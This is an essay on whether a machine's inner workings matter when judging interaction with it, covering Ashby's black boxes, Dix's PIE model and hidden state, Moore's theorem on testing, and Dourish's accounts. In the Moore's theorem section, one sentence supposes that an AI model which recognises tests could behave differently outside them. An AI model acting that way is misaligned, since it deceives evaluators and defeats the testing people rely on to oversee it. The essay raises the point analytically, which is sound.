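# Whether a machine's inner workings matter when judging a person's interaction with it

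## The argument for ignoring what happens inside the machine

A cash machine takes a card, a code and an amount, then dispenses banknotes and deducts the amount from the customer's account. In between, it reads the card, exchanges messages with the bank and feeds notes from a cassette to the slot. Few customers know how it does this, and few would benefit from knowing. If the bank rewrote the software and replaced the note feeder overnight, but the machine showed the same prompts and dispensed cash as quickly as before, a customer who came back the next morning would have no reason to call the visit better or worse than the last one.

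Cases like this suggest a general rule that we can judge a person's interaction with a machine by the machine's inputs and outputs, without considering its inner workings. The rule is easy to accept for a cash machine but harder to accept for an autopilot or an AI system that advises a doctor. Yet the reasoning behind it is not specific to cash machines, so if the rule fails for an autopilot, some step in that reasoning must be false for autopilots. Finding that step requires defining a few terms.

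A black box is a system described only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. A cash machine is a black box to a customer but not to the technician who opens it. A system's mechanism is the internal parts and steps that turn inputs into outputs. Its behaviour is everything it does that an observer can detect from outside, including delays and failures, so a cash machine that pays out in four seconds behaves differently from one that takes forty seconds to pay out the same notes.

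Interaction is the sequence of a person's actions and a machine's responses, each affecting the next. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) use the word in much this way in the textbook chapter *Introduction to interaction*. For them, "pressing the button triggers the command" does not yet describe an interaction, because it leaves out how the design of the button affects the pressing. Typing on a phone keyboard that suggests words is a clearer example, because each letter changes the suggestions, and the suggestions affect which key the typist presses next. What happens depends on both the person and the machine, so two people can have quite different interactions with the same device.

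### Where the idea came from

Circuit designers worked with black boxes before they had the term. Engineers of the 1920s typically took a particular circuit and calculated how it would respond to currents of different frequencies. In his 1926 doctoral thesis, the German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer started with the response an engineer wanted and looked for circuits that would produce it, of which there were many. According to *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000), he later showed that a designer can transform the currents and charges inside a circuit to get a different circuit with the same response at the terminals.

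The website Wordorigins (2020) traces the term *black box* to the black metal housings of early electronic equipment, such as the automatic gun sight on American bombers in 1943, which a gunner worked by turning a dial and pressing a trigger. By the end of the decade, the term no longer referred to colour. Ryder and Kircher (1949), in *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, explained that an engineer can use a transistor in a circuit without knowing its physics, since any black box with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would act the same.

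Meanwhile the method had spread beyond circuits into what became cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), one of the field's founding texts, grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which used an aircraft's track to forecast where it would be when the shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study any object by examining its output and how that output relates to its input. Output meant any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input meant any outside event that modifies the object. They deliberately left out the object's structure, the study of which they called functional analysis.

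By setting internal structure aside, Rosenblueth and colleagues could describe a target-seeking torpedo and a cat chasing a mouse in the same terms, since both pursue a goal through correction or prediction. But they still thought that structure likely affects behaviour, for example that the nervous system of a rat or a dog limits how complex a prediction the animal can make. They ignored structure as a matter of method, which does not settle whether it matters.

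The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the subject its fullest early treatment in a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The chapter describes an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals and has to work out what he can about its contents. This problem sometimes arose in practice, as when someone had to decide whether to send a faulty secret bomb-sight for repair or scrap it, without opening it. The engineer wanted to know what was inside, and he probed the terminals because he could not look.

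Ashby then argued more broadly that people deal with black boxes all their lives. A child learns to open a door by finding out what the handle does to the latch, without seeing the links between them. He thought a bicycle was also a black box, even though all its connecting parts are in view, because what finally joins pedal to wheel is the force between atoms of metal, which nobody sees. A child learns to ride knowing only that pushing the pedals turns the wheels.

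Anyone who insists on knowing a machine's mechanism has to stop at some level of explanation, and the parts at that level are themselves black boxes. This is a better argument for the black-box view than it may seem. The obvious reply is that some levels are more useful to stop at than others. A cyclist who sees that the chain has come off can put it back without knowing any metallurgy.

### The argument in four premises

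The case for leaving the mechanism out runs as follows.

1. A person deals with a machine only through its inputs and outputs.
2. Two machines with the same input-output relation therefore give that person the same interaction.
3. The worth of an interaction depends only on the interaction.

So the mechanism can be left out of the judgement. People who argue this way nearly always rely on a further premise without stating it:

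4. Whoever judges knows the input-output relation well enough.

Premise 1 is almost trivially true if "outputs" covers everything that reaches the person, including the grinding noise and the long wait. But it applies only to dealing with the machine. A customer can also learn about the machine from its manual or a technician, and may then press different buttons.

For premise 2, Ashby supplies the cleanest illustration. One device has an axle that drives a heavy wheel through a spring, while the wheel turns in a trough of liquid that slows it. The other is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Each has one input and one dial for output. With suitable values for the parts, both obey the same equation,

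a d²z/dt² + b dz/dt + cz = w,

where w is the input, z is the output, t is time and a, b and c are constants. Start both from rest and feed any sequence of values into one, and the other will return an identical sequence on its dial. Cover the middle of each and no test at the input, however long it goes on, will tell them apart. Ashby also cites a result of Claude Shannon's about networks of relays (electrically operated switches): an indefinitely large number of different networks can produce any given behaviour. The simplest way to make current flow only when two relays are both on is to put their contacts in series, but there is no end of more roundabout wirings that do the same.

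Ashby's devices match on the input and output he chose, but he said explicitly that every real system has indefinitely many others. For example, someone standing beside the uncovered wheel would hear the liquid slosh. The word "relation" also has to cover past input. In the second edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948), a black box performs an operation on "the present and past of the input".

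Ashby illustrates the problem with a pendulum 40 cm long. An experimenter pulls it to 30°, lets go, and records 10° after a quarter of a second and −24° after another quarter. When the experimenter instead releases it from 10°, the next reading is 3°. The readings after 10° differ because the pendulum was already moving when it passed 10° in the first run. The angle alone therefore doesn't determine the next reading, but the angle together with the pendulum's speed and direction does.

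Cash machines also have hidden state, which is information inside a machine that affects its later outputs but does not show in the present one. A request for £200 may succeed at nine o'clock and fail at ten, even though the screen looks the same both times, because the system keeps a running total against a daily limit. Premise 2 therefore holds only if two machines give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, not just for each single input.

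Premise 3 is a claim about value, so circuit theory has no bearing on it. A person might care that a letter of sympathy came from a program, even if a friend would have written the same words. Defenders of the premise can answer that the hurt begins only when the person finds out, and that finding out is itself part of the interaction. This answer assumes that a person can't lose something without ever noticing.

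Most of the trouble in practice comes from premise 4. The first three premises concern the relation as it really is, while a judge has only as much of it as somebody has observed. Ashby works through a small example. A box has two input states, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. The experimenter writes down seventeen successive pairs of input and output, then sorts them by what followed what:

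| Input | Next output after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no observation | h | f |

Whenever a combination came up more than once, the same output followed, so the experimenter can now predict the next output in seven cases out of eight. The eighth case is g with the input at β. The box showed g only once, at the start, with the input at α. No other output leads back to g, so the experimenter can't restore it with either input and will never see what β would have done. Ashby calls such states inaccessible, and one of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation.

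Someone with the wiring diagram could fill in the empty cell in a minute, which is why premise 4 matters so much. The mechanism adds nothing about behaviour for a judge who has the whole relation, but it is evidence about any gaps in an incomplete table. Tables for real machines have far more than eight cells, and Ashby conceded that the labour of filling them all soon becomes prohibitive.

He also saw a way around this problem, which supports the black-box side. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars wants to know something like whether the cluster will shrink into a ball or spread into a disc, and there are methods for answering that directly, without tracing the path of every star. A bank customer likewise doesn't need the full table, only some assurance that the machine pays out what it debits. What counts as "well enough" depends on the question, and presumably also on how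 much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Those who accept the argument often take more from it than it gives. Three claims lie close together:

- An observer can describe a machine's behaviour without describing its mechanism.
- A judge can assess an interaction without considering the mechanism.
- The user need not know the mechanism.

The claim about description is the most modest. The cyberneticians' method depends on it, and so do the formal models of interactive software that Dix (1991) developed in *Formal Methods for Interactive Systems*. Premises 1 to 4 are meant to establish the claim about judgement. The claim about the user follows from neither, because the judge and the user are usually different people with different records. For example, a testing laboratory may have ten thousand trials on file, while the user has only what is on the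 screen and what they remember from the past week.

A text editor from the floppy-disk era shows how far apart the claims can be. The editor kept the text in its working memory, the buffer, and copied it to the disk only on command. An observer can describe from outside how typing changes the screen, how the save command changes the disk, and how a disk removed before saving does not contain the new text. That description is complete without any mention of memory. But a user who thinks that whatever is on the screen is already on the disk may remove the disk before saving and lose an afternoon's work. Dix mentions this error to warn designers that users may not share their understanding of the system.

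The rule "save before removing the disk" would have prevented the loss without the user knowing about the buffer, and it concerns only inputs and outputs. But it covers only one mishap. The user would need another rule for a power cut, and another for a colleague who copies the disk while the editor is still open. A user who knows that there are two copies of the text, and that only the save command makes them match, can work out all these cases without having met any of them. That user has a mental model, a set of beliefs about how a machine works that can be used to predict what it will do. This model is very rough and leaves out the chips and the code. Users can therefore ignore nearly all of the mechanism, but they need to know the small part that matters here. The computer scientist Paul Dourish has made a similar criticism of interactive software in general.

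### What exactly is under judgement

Even when those claims are kept separate, people may mean different things by judging an interaction. One is judging how well it goes, which is all that Premise 3 is about. A customer who asks for £100 and gets it quickly and without confusion has had a good interaction by any ordinary standard.

Another is how much trust or credit the machine deserves. Trust concerns occasions nobody has observed yet. Imagine two cash machines that have both paid correctly for a year. One has a sensor that catches notes stuck together, and the other has no sensor but has so far held only crisp new notes. Their records are equal, but a bank that knew about the sensor would be foolish to trust them equally. The machines' input-output relations were different all along, as damp notes that stuck together would show, so the example doesn't contradict premise 2. The bank's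 difficulty is with premise 4, because a year of crisp notes left part of the relation unobserved.

Credit is harder to handle this way, because two machines can deserve different credit even when a person's relation to them is the same. Suppose one calculator multiplies and another looks up every product in a stored table, and both give the same answer to every problem that can be keyed in. An accountant has no reason to prefer either. Someone who wants to know whether the device can do arithmetic may well care which one it is, and the worth of the accountant's interaction with it does not settle that question.

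An interaction can also be judged by how well the person acted. A customer who loses money at a cash machine through a fault nobody could have seen has done nothing wrong, even though the interaction went badly. Someone who ignores an "out of order" notice and still gets the cash has been careless but lucky. We judge both customers by what they knew or could reasonably have found out, so the mechanism matters only as far as it affects that. How much a person ought to find out depends on the job. Nobody expects a bank customer to learn how a cash machine dispenses notes, but a pilot may have a duty to learn how the autopilot works, and a pilot who neglects that duty has acted badly even if the flight goes well.

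## Describing and testing a machine from the outside

In the mid-1980s a group of researchers at the University of York tried to state mathematically what makes an interactive program usable. They wanted principles that would fit a whole class of programs, such as text editors, and that a designer could apply before writing any code. Dix, a mathematician in the group, thought these principles should treat the program as a black box as far as possible, and he called this the surface philosophy. He went further than Ashby by defining a machine's hidden state from its inputs and outputs alone, which lets us ask fairly precisely how much of that state a user or tester could ever discover.

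### Why Dix stayed at the surface

Dix's first reason was that a design meant to serve users should concern what they meet, and they don't meet the processor or the programming language. His other reason came from software engineering, where a specification should state what a program does and leave the programmer to decide how. He cited the computer scientist Cliff Jones's warning that a specification can settle implementation details by accident. For example, a designer may want a program to accept keys that the user presses while it is busy. The programmer could store the keys in a block of memory, but the requirement is only that they take effect later. Dix therefore defined this kind of buffering by what happens at the keyboard and the screen.

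Dix (1995), in *Formal Methods*, recommended specifying a program's behaviour precisely while leaving its algorithms and data structures open. He pointed out that many programs behave in obscure ways that nobody can have designed, and he blamed decisions made during programming. When a programmer comes across a question that the specification does not answer, earlier choices about the code may have already settled it.

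*Abstract, generic models of interactive systems* (Dix, 1988) uses a radio to explain the word "surface". Dix wanted to study everything the radio does, as seen from outside. The word can mislead because someone asked to study a radio's surface might take out the circuits and keep the case, with its knobs and grille. The empty case and the working radio are very different black boxes, since only the working radio plays anything.

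Dix took a similar view of the user. He considered psychologists' models of users' goals and thought processes useful for evaluating existing systems, but left them out of his own models. His results therefore assume an ideal user who perceives and reasons perfectly. If that user can't work out what a program will do next, a real user can't either. But a program that the ideal user can predict may still be unpredictable to a real one, and Dix expected that designers would always need some informal psychology as well.

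### The PIE model

In *Abstract models of interactive systems*, Dix and Runciman (1985) express the surface philosophy as a model called PIE, after its three parts. P is the set of all sequences of commands that a user could enter, including the empty sequence. E is the set of effects the system can have on the user. I, the interpretation function, maps each sequence p in P to the effect it produces, I(p).

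What counts as a command or an effect depends on the question being asked. A command may be a single keystroke or a whole operation such as "delete this paragraph", and an effect may be the screen image or the full text of a document. For his own word processor, Dix treated the screen as the effect and defined I(p) as "what I see when I have typed the keystrokes p". This function describes the word processor completely, though nobody could write it out.

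Because I applies to the whole sequence and not just to the latest command, the model takes account of past input from the start. In the simplest of Dix's examples this hardly matters. A calculator has only digit keys, and each digit adds itself to a running total:

I(empty sequence) = 0

I(pc) = I(p) + c

Here pc means the sequence p followed by the digit c. After someone presses 3 and 4, the display shows 7, and pressing 5 will change it to 12. A person who sees only the 7 can predict the 12 without knowing whether the 7 came from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2.

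An ordinary pocket calculator is not fully transparent, because a user can't always tell from the display what a key will do. The display shows 4 after both "3+4" and "5+4", but pressing "=" then gives 7 in the first case and 9 in the second.

Dix also gave his adding calculator a memory. The key MS stores the current total, and MR brings the stored number back to the display. Suppose three people press different keys on three of these calculators:

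| Keys pressed | Display | Memory | Display after MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, MS, 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, MS, 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Put side by side on a desk, the calculators look the same until somebody presses MR.

Dix and Runciman called this the "gone for a cup of tea" problem. A user leaves the machine, comes back having forgotten what they typed, and has only the display to go on. The system is predictable if the display is always enough. Formally, for all command sequences p, q and r,

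if I(p) = I(q), then I(pr) = I(qr).

In words, if two histories have led to the same effect, any continuation r must have the same effect after both. The adding calculator meets this condition, but the calculator with a memory fails it whatever number it shows, because any total can occur with any stored number.

Few programs would be useful if their screens met this condition. A word processor with a predictable screen could not have any text out of view for the user to scroll to, and Dix and Runciman thought such a system would be little more than a notice board. If "effect" instead means the entire contents of the machine's memory, the condition holds trivially and does nothing for the user. They wanted something in between, where the user can find out whatever will matter next by looking around without doing any damage. Even a system like that could be inconvenient to use. Dix noted that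 a screen showing all its characters upside down would satisfy his principles as well as a normal one.

The PIE model also leaves out time. I(p) gives the effect of a sequence p, but not how long that effect took to appear. Dix and Runciman admitted that questions about timing were hard to frame in their model. Dix later added that the model can't describe most computer games, and he built a separate one for timing. Anyone who relies on premise 2, that the same input-output relation gives the same interaction, needs a relation that includes the delays.

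Which inputs are physically possible also matters. Dix imagined software for a cash dispenser that asks for the customer's PIN, then reads the card, then pays out. The software has no fault as a function from inputs to outputs. But on some dispensers a plastic screen covers the keypad until the customer inserts a card, so nobody could enter the PIN the software needs first.

### Hidden state without a mechanism

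If a machine's display doesn't determine what the machine will do, something else about it must. For the calculator with a memory, the natural candidate is the stored number. Dix showed that referring to this number need not be a claim about the inside of the machine, although it sounds like one.

Dix compares histories. Two histories p and q leave the machine in the same state if I(pr) = I(qr) for every continuation r, including the empty one, which means the user will never see a difference, whatever they do next. On the calculator, "4, MS, 5" and "2, 2, MS, 5" leave the same state, with a total of 9 and a 4 in memory. "7, MS, 2" leaves a different state, and pressing MR reveals the difference. Grouping all possible histories by the state they leave gives one group for each pair of total and stored number. Dix called the resulting description the monotone closure, which is the least information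 about the past that determines everything the machine will do in future.

Dix's method makes the fewest distinctions that a correct description of the machine can make. Suppose an engineer describes the calculator with her own set of states, where the state determines the display and, together with the next key, the next state. If two histories lead to the same state in her description, the displays will match from then on whenever the same keys are pressed, so Dix's method groups those histories together. Her description may separate histories that his method groups together, for instance because it includes a log of key presses that never affects the display, but it can't merge histories that his method separates without getting some prediction wrong.

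All of this uses only the function I. One calculator might keep the stored number in a dedicated circuit. Another might instead keep a list of every key pressed since it was switched on and search back through it for the last MS whenever the user presses MR. A technician who opened the second calculator would find no part that holds the stored number, yet both calculators have the same I and therefore the same monotone closure. On either calculator, saying that the user "has a 4 in memory" describes what MR will do.

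This makes the black-box position much stronger. Critics can rightly object that users need to know about hidden state, as the owner of the unsaved document on the floppy disk did. But a defender can reply that hidden state is a fact about behaviour to the extent that it ever makes a difference, so a full description of behaviour already includes it.

The reply is right, though the full description can be hard to obtain. For Dix's word processor, the monotone closure (the parts of the state that could ever affect the view) includes at least the off-screen text, an invisible marked position, the last search and replacement, the last deleted item and the tab settings. He wanted designers to list these parts for every view a program offers, then ask how the user could find out about each one. Making the list is harder than it looks, because the designer has to consider all possible future inputs.

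For some systems, no general procedure can determine how much hidden state the behaviour requires. Dix wrote of the monotone closure that "it is there, but inaccessible", and gave the example of a machine that takes three numbers at a time. At the nth turn it receives x, y and z, and prints 1 if xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and 0 if not. Whether it needs to keep count after the second turn depends on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy the equation when n is greater than 2. If the theorem is true, the machine prints 0 on every later turn and has nothing to remember, but otherwise the count matters. Dix wrote this in 1991, and Andrew Wiles published his proof of the theorem only in 1995. Until then, a person could have had the complete program without knowing how much hidden state its behaviour required.

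### Seeing every screen without knowing the text

A user might hope to get round hidden state by looking at everything the machine can show. Dix discovered a problem with this when he tried to give a precise meaning to the slogan "what you see is what you get". He took a very small editor, whose text is a string of 0s and 1s and whose window shows two neighbouring characters at a time. The sign « marks the position before the start of the text, and » the position after the end. For two different texts, moving the window from start to end gives these displays:

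| Text | Displays, from start to end |
|---|---|
| 0100 | «0, 01, 10, 00, 0» |
| 0010 | «0, 00, 01, 10, 0» |

Both rows contain the same five displays. A person with a photograph of every screen the editor can produce couldn't tell whether the text was 0100 or 0010, even if they knew it had four characters. The contents of a display don't determine where in the text it comes from, which Dix called aliasing.

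Even a complete set of photographs is a poor substitute for the input-output relation, because it records the outputs without the commands that led to them. A user who goes to the top of the text and scrolls down one step at a time will see 01 before 00 if the text is 0100, and will know the text after seeing all the displays in order. Dix called this kind of plan a strategy. At each step the user chooses the next commands based on what they have seen so far, and eventually stops. The editor could also solve the problem by showing a position number beside each pair of characters.

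Users of larger systems can also mistake one context for another. Dix mentioned programmers who edit the wrong one of two similar functions, and a user who copies a file to change the copy but opens the original by mistake. If the editor doesn't display the file name, nothing on the screen will reveal the mistake. Dix himself often confused windows connected to different computers. A scroll bar or line number shows users where they are in a file, but he suspected that they ignore it unless they already know they might be in the wrong place.

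Inspecting a document can also change it. A user could see all of one by deleting it line by line from the top, but this would destroy it. Dix therefore required sensible strategies to be passive, meaning that they leave the document unchanged. Ideally they would also return the whole system to its earlier state, but he thought this too much to require of every step, since even scrolling usually moves the cursor.

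### When Dix opened the box

Dix allowed for exceptions from the start. Sometimes a user can perceive part of the mechanism, and a model of what the user encounters should include that part. The mechanism may be visible because of bad design, as when a program stops with the message "stack overflow", which only makes sense to someone who knows how programs use memory. It can also be acceptable for users to know about the mechanism. Users of an operating system know that files are separate from the programs that open them, and someone moving a radio around to improve reception can do it better if they know there is a coil inside to align.

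The mouse was a harder case. When a user clicks on an icon, the effect depends on what the screen shows at that position, which depends on everything done before. A PIE can describe this correctly, because its function I applies to the whole history, but people could not think with such a description. A designer would have to derive the meaning of each click from all earlier clicks, while any user would say that the click opens the folder under the pointer. Dix thought that describing commands by reference to the current display was truer to the spirit of interaction. His later models therefore divide the system into parts, such as the object that the user is editing and the display that shows it.

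He described the machine's inner workings only where he had to and where it was very clear how users understood the system. Users' ideas about the inside differ from one another's and from the designer's. A novice may not notice where the operating system ends and a programming environment begins, and a model that separates the two would then not describe the system as the novice experiences it. I think this is a good reason to be cautious about which internal structure to include in a model, but it doesn't suggest that users are better off without any.

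### What a user can find out by trying

A user who knows exactly how a system responds to every sequence of commands may still not know which sequence it has received. Dix compared two versions of a simple editor to show how much this depends on the design. In one, the key # undoes the last command, and pressing # again restores it. A user returning from a tea break cannot tell from the screen what # will bring up, but can find out by pressing it once to reveal the hidden text and again to return everything to where it was.

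The other editor looks like an improvement. It has a series of undo keys, #1, #2, #3 and so on, and #n restores the text as it stood n commands ago. Suppose the screen shows the single letter *a*. The user may have just opened the editor and typed *a*. Or they may have typed *a*, pressed #1, #2 and #3, each of which left the screen blank, and then typed *a* again. Pressing #1, #2 or #3 now gives a blank screen in both cases. Only #4 gives different results, restoring the earlier *a* in the longer history and a blank screen in the shorter one.

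Trying #4 would help the user little, because a longer run of undos would have hidden the first *a* from that key too. Dix proved that no finite strategy can separate every pair of histories, even though every pair has a key that separates it. Any finite strategy has a largest number n among the undo keys it uses, and some histories differ only more than n commands back.

### Moore's theorem

Unlike this user, testers usually don't know the function I and have to work it out from experiments. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore examined how much such experiments can establish. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state has an output, and each input moves the machine from one state to the next. The experimenter may have several identical copies, all starting in the same state, so a test that ruins one copy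 doesn't prevent another test. This solves the problem of Ashby's inaccessible states, which an experimenter with a single box could never get back to.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine. For any machine S and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced exactly the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from S.

For the proof, suppose the longest run in the experiment used 1,000 inputs, and let T be a machine that contains a copy of S and a counter. T gives the same outputs as S for the first 1,000 inputs and a different one at input 1,001. The counter gives T many more states than S, but still a finite number. Every result of the experiment fits T as well as it fits S. A run of 1,001 inputs would distinguish T from S, but a machine with a longer counter would fit the new results.

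T is less contrived than it may seem, since trial software that stops working after thirty days is much like it, and an AI model that recognises tests could behave differently outside them without counting. The theorem shows only that such machines are possible, and a tester may have excellent grounds for thinking that nobody has built one. A bank that buys a cash machine from a reputable maker doesn't seriously consider that it might start paying out double at the millionth withdrawal. But the bank's confidence rests on what it knows about the maker and about how people build cash machines, because the withdrawals so far fit both possibilities equally well.

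If the tester knows a limit on the number of states, tests of limited length are enough to show whether S and a rival behave the same. If both machines have at most n states and give the same outputs for every input sequence of up to 2n − 2 steps, they will always give the same outputs. We can prove this by sorting the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, into groups by their present output. We then split any group in which the same input takes some members to one group and some to another, and repeat until no group splits. Each round adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so if we start with two groups, the splitting ends within 2n − 2 rounds. Each round corresponds to one more input in the test, so any difference between the machines will show up within 2n − 2 steps.

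If the tester knows a limit n on the number of states, a finite experiment can determine the whole relation, including the sequences nobody has tried. A counter like the one in T can't defeat this experiment, because a machine with at most n states can't count past the end of it. But the tester can't learn the limit from the same kind of experiment, since T would pass any test of whether the machine has few states. The limit has to come from a fact about the mechanism, such as the size of the machine's memory.

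The limit may also be useless in practice. A device with one kilobyte of memory can be in as many as 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no one will run a test with twice that many steps.

### A lock with ten keys

Even a machine with very few states can be impractical to work out by testing it from the outside. An electronic lock, for example, might have ten keys and a secret six-digit sequence. If the user enters the right six digits, the lock opens. Otherwise it clears itself after the sixth digit and waits for another attempt, without showing how many digits were right. There are a million possible sequences, but the lock needs only twelve states: one for waiting, one for open, and ten to record how many digits the user has entered and whether they have all been correct.

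A tester who doesn't know the code has to try codes one at a time. At ten seconds each, trying all million would take about 116 days nonstop. After 1,000 failures, 999,000 codes are still possible, and the lock might also be broken and never open. After 999,999 failures, the tester still can't tell whether the last code works or the lock is broken. Knowing that the lock has twelve states doesn't reduce the number of codes to try, because each of the million possible locks has twelve.

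Someone who opens the case and reads the code from the circuit can finish in a minute. A small change to the outputs would help nearly as much. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the tester could find the digits one by one, with at most ten attempts for each and sixty in all. The mechanism would hardly have changed, but the tester could observe more of its state. How much anyone can learn by testing a black box depends a great deal on which signals its maker has made observable.

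The owner of the lock doesn't need to study the circuit or spend 116 days testing sequences, because somebody told her the code. She can predict what the lock will do for any sequence she enters, even if she has no idea how it works. Most people learn what their machines do this way. This supports the black-box view, because it shows that a person can know the input-output relation without having observed it. But whoever told her had to know the code, and the person who set it did not find it by trying a million sequences.

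### What this does to the premises

Premise 2 holds up for prediction. If two machines have the same I, and I includes delays among the effects, then no sequence of commands can distinguish them, and anyone who knew all of I could predict both.

But nobody observes the whole of I. Even a device with a single button has infinitely many possible sequences of presses, and a test covers finitely many of them. To infer the rest, a judge has to assume, for example, that the machine has no counter that changes its behavior after many presses, or that it responds similarly to similar inputs. Premise 4, that the judge knows the relation well enough, therefore depends on how good those assumptions are. Support for them comes partly from experience with other machines and partly from knowing how this one works.

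How much support the judge needs depends on the question, as Ashby's astronomer found with the star cluster. A buyer of the lock might want to know whether a thief who enters codes at random is likely to get in. Trying 3,000 random codes without opening the lock gives a fairly good answer. If one code in a thousand worked, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be about 5%. The test takes a little over eight hours, and the buyer doesn't have to open the case.

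Suppose the buyer wants to know whether the maker left a second code in the lock for its own use. The same 3,000 attempts have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The buyer can keep trying codes for most of four months, take the maker's word, or open the case.

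## What users lose when the workings are hidden

Programmers are often in the same position as the buyer of the lock, but most of them never look inside the software they use and are glad they don't have to. Someone writing a spreadsheet program uses a package of mathematical routines that somebody else wrote. She knows what the package accepts and returns, and has probably never read its code. Computer scientists call this abstraction, which means describing a piece of software by what it does for the programs and people that use it, while hiding how it does it.

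In *Accounting for System Behaviour*, Dourish (1995) gave two reasons why programmers depend on abstraction. They can build large systems out of parts they don't fully understand, and they can replace one part without changing the others if the new part fits the same description. For example, a company can swap its mathematical package for a faster one, and the spreadsheet that uses it will keep working. Users benefit because they have less to learn. Someone who presses "print" doesn't need to know that the computer converts the letter into a special file before sending it to the printer.

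Nobody could use a computer without any abstraction. In *On “Technomethodology”*, Dourish and Button (1998) traced a computer's layers from the command that copies a file down to the pulses in its transistors, and noted that even the 0s and 1s simplify continuous voltages. Ashby's remark about the atoms in a bicycle applies here too, so the practical question is how much each layer should hide.

Programmers usually assume that if a component behaves as described, its users don't need to know how it works. Dourish objected that software differs in this respect from mathematical abstractions. He compared software components to icebergs, because what lies below the surface affects how people should treat them. Some of it also always shows through, in size limits, slowness and behavior over time.

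Dourish and Button give the example of a programmer who wants to put many small objects on a screen. If each new window takes little time and memory, she can give every object its own. If each takes a lot, she would do better to create one large window and divide up the space herself. The standard description of a window system covers what a window does but not how much time and memory it uses, so she has to find that out another way.

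### The copier that stops halfway

Dourish's main example is a digital photocopier that people can also control over a network. A user has a 20-page document on ten double-sided sheets and asks for six double-sided copies, which will take 60 sheets. Halfway through the job, the copier runs out of paper.

What the user now has depends on how the copier works. Some copiers finish one copy before they start the next, so the 30 printed sheets make three complete documents. Others print six of the first sheet, then six of the second, and so on, so the 30 sheets make six copies of pages 1 to 10, without the second half of the document. A display showing "30 of 60 sheets" would be correct in both cases.

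To finish the job on another copier, the user needs to know whether this one has made three complete documents or six copies of pages 1 to 10. He should order three more copies of the whole document in the first case and six copies of pages 11 to 20 in the second. If he wrongly assumes that he has three complete documents, he will end up with three complete documents from the other copier and six first halves from this one.

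A user at the copier can look in the tray, but a user at a desk down the corridor has to rely on the display. Dourish asked how the display program could get that information. The manufacturer may have written this program for copying, scanning and faxing in general, separately from the software that does the copying. If so, the copying software is a black box to the display program's author as well as to the user.

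One solution is to build details of how this copier works into the display program. The display will then be accurate, but anyone who changes the copying software may have to change the display program too, and anyone who adds a new service will have to rewrite it. Alternatively, the display program can infer what is happening from signs such as disk and network activity. This keeps the display program separate from the copying software, but the inference may be wrong or out of date.

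The problem also arises when nothing has broken down. The user may have to decide whether to let a colleague interrupt a long job to copy one urgent page, or whether to stop and adjust the print quality. Both decisions depend on what the copier has done so far.

### The file copy that fails at 40%

In Dourish's other example, a user copies a file from her computer to a server on the network while a progress bar fills on the screen. At 40% the copy fails with the message "remote volume unavailable". She might conclude that 40% of the file is now on the server, but the network cable may have been unplugged from the start. Dourish thought it most likely that none of the file was on the server, because the computer had read 40% of it from its own disk before trying to reach the server.

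For example, suppose the file is 10 megabytes and the computer collects data in a temporary store, called a buffer, sending the data over the network only when the buffer is full. If the buffer holds 4 megabytes, the computer will first try to contact the server after reading 40% of the file. If the buffer holds all 10, the computer will read the whole file before it sends anything. If the server's disk then fills up after storing 4 megabytes, the bar will have reached 100% before the server reports that it is full, which is another failure Dourish mentions.

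| Buffer | What goes wrong | Share read from the user's disk | Share stored on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 MB | The server never answers | 40% | 0% |
| 10 MB | The server's disk fills up | 100% | 40% |

In both cases the bar shows the share read from the user's disk, but she wants to know the share stored on the server. When she copies between two disks on her own computer, the two figures stay close, so she has had no reason to distinguish them.

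Dourish and Button considered giving local and remote folders different icons, but thought this would not be enough. How well copying works also depends on distance, network traffic and what other people are doing at the time, and no set of icons could show all of that. Better error messages would help only after a failure, so they would be no use to someone who wants to know whether the copy will finish before her lift home arrives.

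### Accounts

Dourish proposed that the component doing the work supply a description of what it is doing, which he called an account. The photocopier's copying software would offer its usual commands along with a description of the order in which it copies pages and moves paper. The display program could then show that the 30 sheets are three complete copies, even if its programmer knew nothing about this model of copier.

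Unlike a manual, an account is causally connected to the activity it describes. The software produces the account as it runs, so the account changes when the activity does. Dourish also wanted changes to the account to change what the system does. For example, the user with the failed file copy could move the progress bar's counting point from her own disk to the server. Dourish took this idea from programming languages in which a running program contains a description of itself that programmers can alter.

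Dourish required an account to be accurate at all times but allowed designers to relax its precision, so it may leave out a great deal of detail. Even fairly simple copiers work on several pages at once to save time, yet an account may describe them as copying one page at a time. This is acceptable if the copier can put itself into a state that fits the account whenever a user might step in. If someone presses stop while three sheets are in the rollers, the copier could finish those sheets and then report the total. If it counted them as finished while they were still blank, the account would be inaccurate, and adding detail about the rollers wouldn't correct it.

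Dourish also wanted accounts to show what he called inherent structure, the structure that different ways of carrying out a task have in common. Any system that copies a file has a chain of places where data can wait, and rules for when data moves from one place to the next. The size of a buffer and the make of the network card are details of a particular system. An account that leaves them out keeps the main benefit of abstraction, because a programmer can replace the buffer without making the account obsolete.

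A defender of the black-box view could accept everything in such an account. Someone at the server can check from outside whether the data has arrived, so its arrival is a fact about behaviour, as Dix's hidden state was. But an outside observer has to infer what the system is doing from the available signs, as the display program did from disk activity. An account comes from the component itself, and the causal connection keeps it correct.

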